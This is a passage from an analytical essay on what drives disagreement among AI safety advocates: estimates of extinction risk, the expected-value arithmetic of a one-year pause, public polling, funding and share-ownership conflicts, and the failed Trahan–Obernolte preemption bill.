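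The dispute over Anthropic is a larger example. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's fiercest critics now include people from the AI safety community, which supplied most of its early employees. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, attributes such disagreements to how hard people think it is to make AI safe, rather than to party politics. Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problem is difficult but within reach of the company's methods, and inadequate to people who think it goes well beyond them.

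However, political views can also affect estimates of the danger. A person's P(doom) depends partly on what they expect companies and governments to do. Someone who trusts companies to stop when they see warning signs will give a lower number than someone who doesn't, even if the two agree on every technical question.

### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

The exchange between Matthew Barnett and Kokotajlo under *AI regulation is unsafe* shows how much depends on the estimate. If AI would prevent every death without a pause, as Barnett assumes, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of people now alive, or about 56 million. If only people now alive count, the pause must cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

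| Risk of extinction without a pause | Cut needed | Share of the risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 7% |
| 40% | 0.7 points | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.7 points | 0.9% |

The required absolute cut in risk is the same in every row, but it is much easier to believe that a pause would remove 1% of a large risk than 7% of a small one. Two people could therefore share the same politics and moral outlook, agree about the cost, and still disagree about the pause.

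The simple rule is in fact a little too hard on the pause, because some of the people who die during it would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let p be the risk without a pause and p′ the risk with one. Without a pause, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − p. With one, it is 0.993 × (1 − p′). The pause saves lives on average when:

p − p′ > 0.007 × (1 − p), approximately

If the risk is 10%, the reduction needed falls only slightly, to 0.63 percentage points. If it is 80%, the reduction needed falls to 0.14 points, less than a five-hundredth of the risk. A high estimate of the danger therefore makes the required reduction smaller, and also makes a reduction of any given size easier to achieve.

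Another commenter, Amalthea, pointed out that the relevant number is the risk if somebody builds powerful AI, which is higher than the overall risk. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10%, and the chance that anyone will build powerful AI at 50%, should use 20% when considering a pause that begins just before it is built.

Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who mostly care about those now alive, a one-year pause must cut the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. He also guessed that a one-year pause would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If one year cuts the risk by ten points, his minimum, ten years would cut it by twenty, and the delay would offset about seven of those points. By his rough guesses, the longer pause would then be better, with a net gain of about 13 points against 9.3. If the risk is roughly 10%, as Barnett estimates, a ten-year pause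 would have to remove about 70% of it to make up for the delay.

Barnett granted that a one-year pause might meet the standard, but he doubted people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about what a pause would achieve. Ideology may have some influence here, since Barnett also cited totalitarianism and public choice arguments against very strong controls. A person who expects governments to waste the year, or to use it to develop military AI, will expect a smaller benefit from a pause.

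Moral outlook changes the calculation in other ways. Barnett thinks morality may be partial, and he doesn't want to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the species survives. If the person who matters most is a relative with a one in ten chance of dying this year, the simple rule requires a cut of ten percentage points instead of 0.7. Kokotajlo thought a pause would be worth it even for an elderly relative who might avoid dying of cancer without one.

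Counting future people greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the pause. On the estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live, a reduction of about six in a billion would balance the 56 million deaths. But every other permanent harm then matters just as much. If the pause raised the risk of permanent tyranny by more than it lowered the risk of extinction, a longtermist would have good reason to oppose it.

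Views about the moral value of AI systems matter too. Barnett thinks that even AI with goals unlike ours would probably have moral value, so human extinction would be a less complete loss. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks finds this sort of thinking alarming, and in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Surprisingly, his complaint is the opposite of that made by critics on the left, who tend to blame utilitarianism for an excessive fear of extinction.

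Longtermism alone doesn't explain why Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about the pause either, since both are sympathetic to the ordinary version of the view.

### Opposed politics, shared worry

The converse test is whether political opponents agree when they share a worry. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

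Party politics could hardly have produced that list. But the statement mentioned several fears, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and extinction, so people with very different estimates of P(doom) could sign it. It also didn't specify who would enforce the ban. The statement is good evidence that a shared worry can lead people to agree on whether to act, but very little evidence that it leads them to agree on how.

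Polls of the public show a similar pattern. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 1 June, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. The total was almost the same, at 64%, but the gap between the parties was wider, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view.

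President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax ten days before the September poll began, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the polls used different samples and wording, which might explain the wider gap. Even YouGov's total was six points higher when it asked a similar question three weeks before its June poll.

People can also want slower AI without expecting extinction. YouGov asked Americans, without naming Yudkowsky, whether they agreed with his claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, so at least 43% of Americans thought AI was moving too quickly but did not endorse that claim. Some of them may still have a high P(doom), since a person who puts the risk of extinction at 30% would reasonably disagree that everyone will die.

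Many people have other worries. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on both, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

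The public agrees much less about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but 28% chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that members of the two parties were equally concerned about AI but had different views on regulation. These results are consistent with politics limiting the remedies people consider more than it affects how much they worry.

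Few of these people seem to trust the government much. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a later poll in which 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too fast and 63% lacked faith in the federal government to regulate it properly. At least 23% of voters must hold both views. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

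The mix of alarm about AI and distrust of government in the LessWrong surveys is therefore common among ordinary voters. Voters' trust in government may also depend on who is in office. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans, whose party held the White House, were divided.

### Money and careers

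Money could push proposals in two directions. People paid by donors who fear AI to work on its dangers have an incentive to emphasize those dangers. AI companies also make some safety-minded employees rich, giving them a reason to be lenient towards the companies.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest effective altruist funder, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The article argues that much of the AI money supports a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. In 2023 Politico reported that the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was supporting fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

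During the row over slowing AI down, Wang (2026) made a stronger accusation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the campaigners were insincere, because most political campaigns involve planning and donors.

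Funding on this scale must affect how many people work on AI policy and how often legislators hear from them. It is harder to say that the money determines their beliefs, because a donor who fears AI will naturally hire people who already fear it too.

Advocates' ties to AI companies could influence their proposals more than ideology does. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. Some of these ties come from careers. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his move from the funder, where he had led a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, to a job helping to design Claude's character.

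KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs. If the company's pledge covers 5% of all its stock, it was worth about $75 billion when Anthropic went public at roughly $1.5 trillion. That is nearly 90 times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, although much of Anthropic's pledge may go to causes other than AI.

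These pledges make simple greed a less convincing explanation, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A founder who plans to give everything away still has a reason to want a high share price if a fall would mean fewer malaria nets or less safety research. In a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's move, readers debated whether holding company shares distorts judgement. One reader had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, which only partly addresses that worry.

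Events around Anthropic's stock market listing are hard to explain by money alone. Prominent safety figures broke with the company just as it was about to make many of their friends rich. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own. Jacob Coxon, who says he left the company before his shares vested, spoke to the crowd.

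Williams could reply that one would expect this pattern if money mattered. The protesters wanted a ban, while Amodei, who owns a great deal of Anthropic stock, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. But beliefs could produce the same pattern, because people who think a company is reckless tend to leave it or never join. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what employees thought about the danger before they received shares, and whether they changed their minds afterwards.

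The new donors don't agree on a policy either. In *The Flood*, written before the flotation, Leicht calls the range of their views "astounding". Some want to nationalise the laboratories, and others want to recognise them as responsible stewards. Some would keep the strongest models inside the companies, while others think gradual public release is the only safe way to learn. Leicht worries that only a few advocacy groups are ready to spend the money, so donors may pay for policies they don't especially like. In that case the money would give more influence to the views those groups already held.

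### The deal on preemption

Leicht's main example of coalition politics is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented in the House in 2026. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have given the industry the federal preemption it had long wanted, overriding many state laws on AI development.

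Prominent safety groups rejected the deal. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht gives two reasons for the rejection. The groups expected to get a better deal later, because public concern was growing and state laws were getting stronger. They were also committed to the alliance that had defeated the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That alliance included child safety groups, trade unions and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

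Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. The groups could also have had a simpler reason, since preemption may itself make people less safe. Mowshowitz, a writer with no alliance of unions and parents to hold together, thinks a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

The advertisements are better evidence of coalition politics than the rejection is. A group worried only about catastrophe would have had little reason to talk about school shootings, unless it thought voters wouldn't listen to anything else.

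The decision to wait is also hard to reconcile with some advocates' own beliefs. Suppose a law passed now would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a better one next year would cut it by four. If no catastrophe can happen in the meantime, waiting makes sense when the better law has more than a 50% chance of passing. The chance must be higher if a catastrophe could happen within the year. People who expect superhuman AI very soon should therefore be quicker to accept a flawed deal, unless they think it would do almost nothing or would block a better one. Leicht himself thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway, so rejecting it may have made little difference.

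Coalitions also affect what advocates propose. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce the danger and also serve a government's other aims. AI that helps develop vaccines could protect people against engineered pathogens and also appeal to ministers who want economic growth. Better monitoring of AI could appeal to security officials. Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be real, and opposes promoting safety measures under false pretences.

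That advice is sensible for a campaigner, but it makes published proposals a poor guide to what advocates believe. An advocate who suggests a monitoring institute might think monitoring is enough, or might prefer a halt but think it hopeless. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a related change, in which many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, partly because a niche ideology gets in the way of large political alliances. If so, surveys of self-described effective altruists will miss some of the people with the most influence on policy.

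### The missing data

A better survey would ask the same advocates about their politics, their P(doom), their trust in particular institutions, how much they think each measure would reduce the danger, and which measures they support. It would also ask who pays them and whether they own shares in an AI company.

The existing samples are too small to show whether ideology explains support for the proposals. If half of the roughly 125 researchers in AE Studio's survey were progressives, the difference in support for a pause between them and the other half would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Only a very large effect of politics would be detectable, and also separating people by how dangerous they think AI is would make the estimates less precise.

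An experiment could test the role of institutional trust more directly. Researchers could describe the same one-year pause to everyone but randomly vary who enforces it: a council led by the United States and China, the Trump administration, a Democratic administration, or private certifiers. If support among people with the same P(doom) depended on the enforcer, trust would be affecting their choices. If they supported the pause whoever enforced it, the critics' charge of too much faith in government would look stronger.

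Coalition politics is harder to study because groups make the important decisions in private. Leicht reports that safety groups rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft, but cannot say what they would have accepted without their allies. Interviews with the people who made that decision, or a record of the terms they discussed, would help answer that question.
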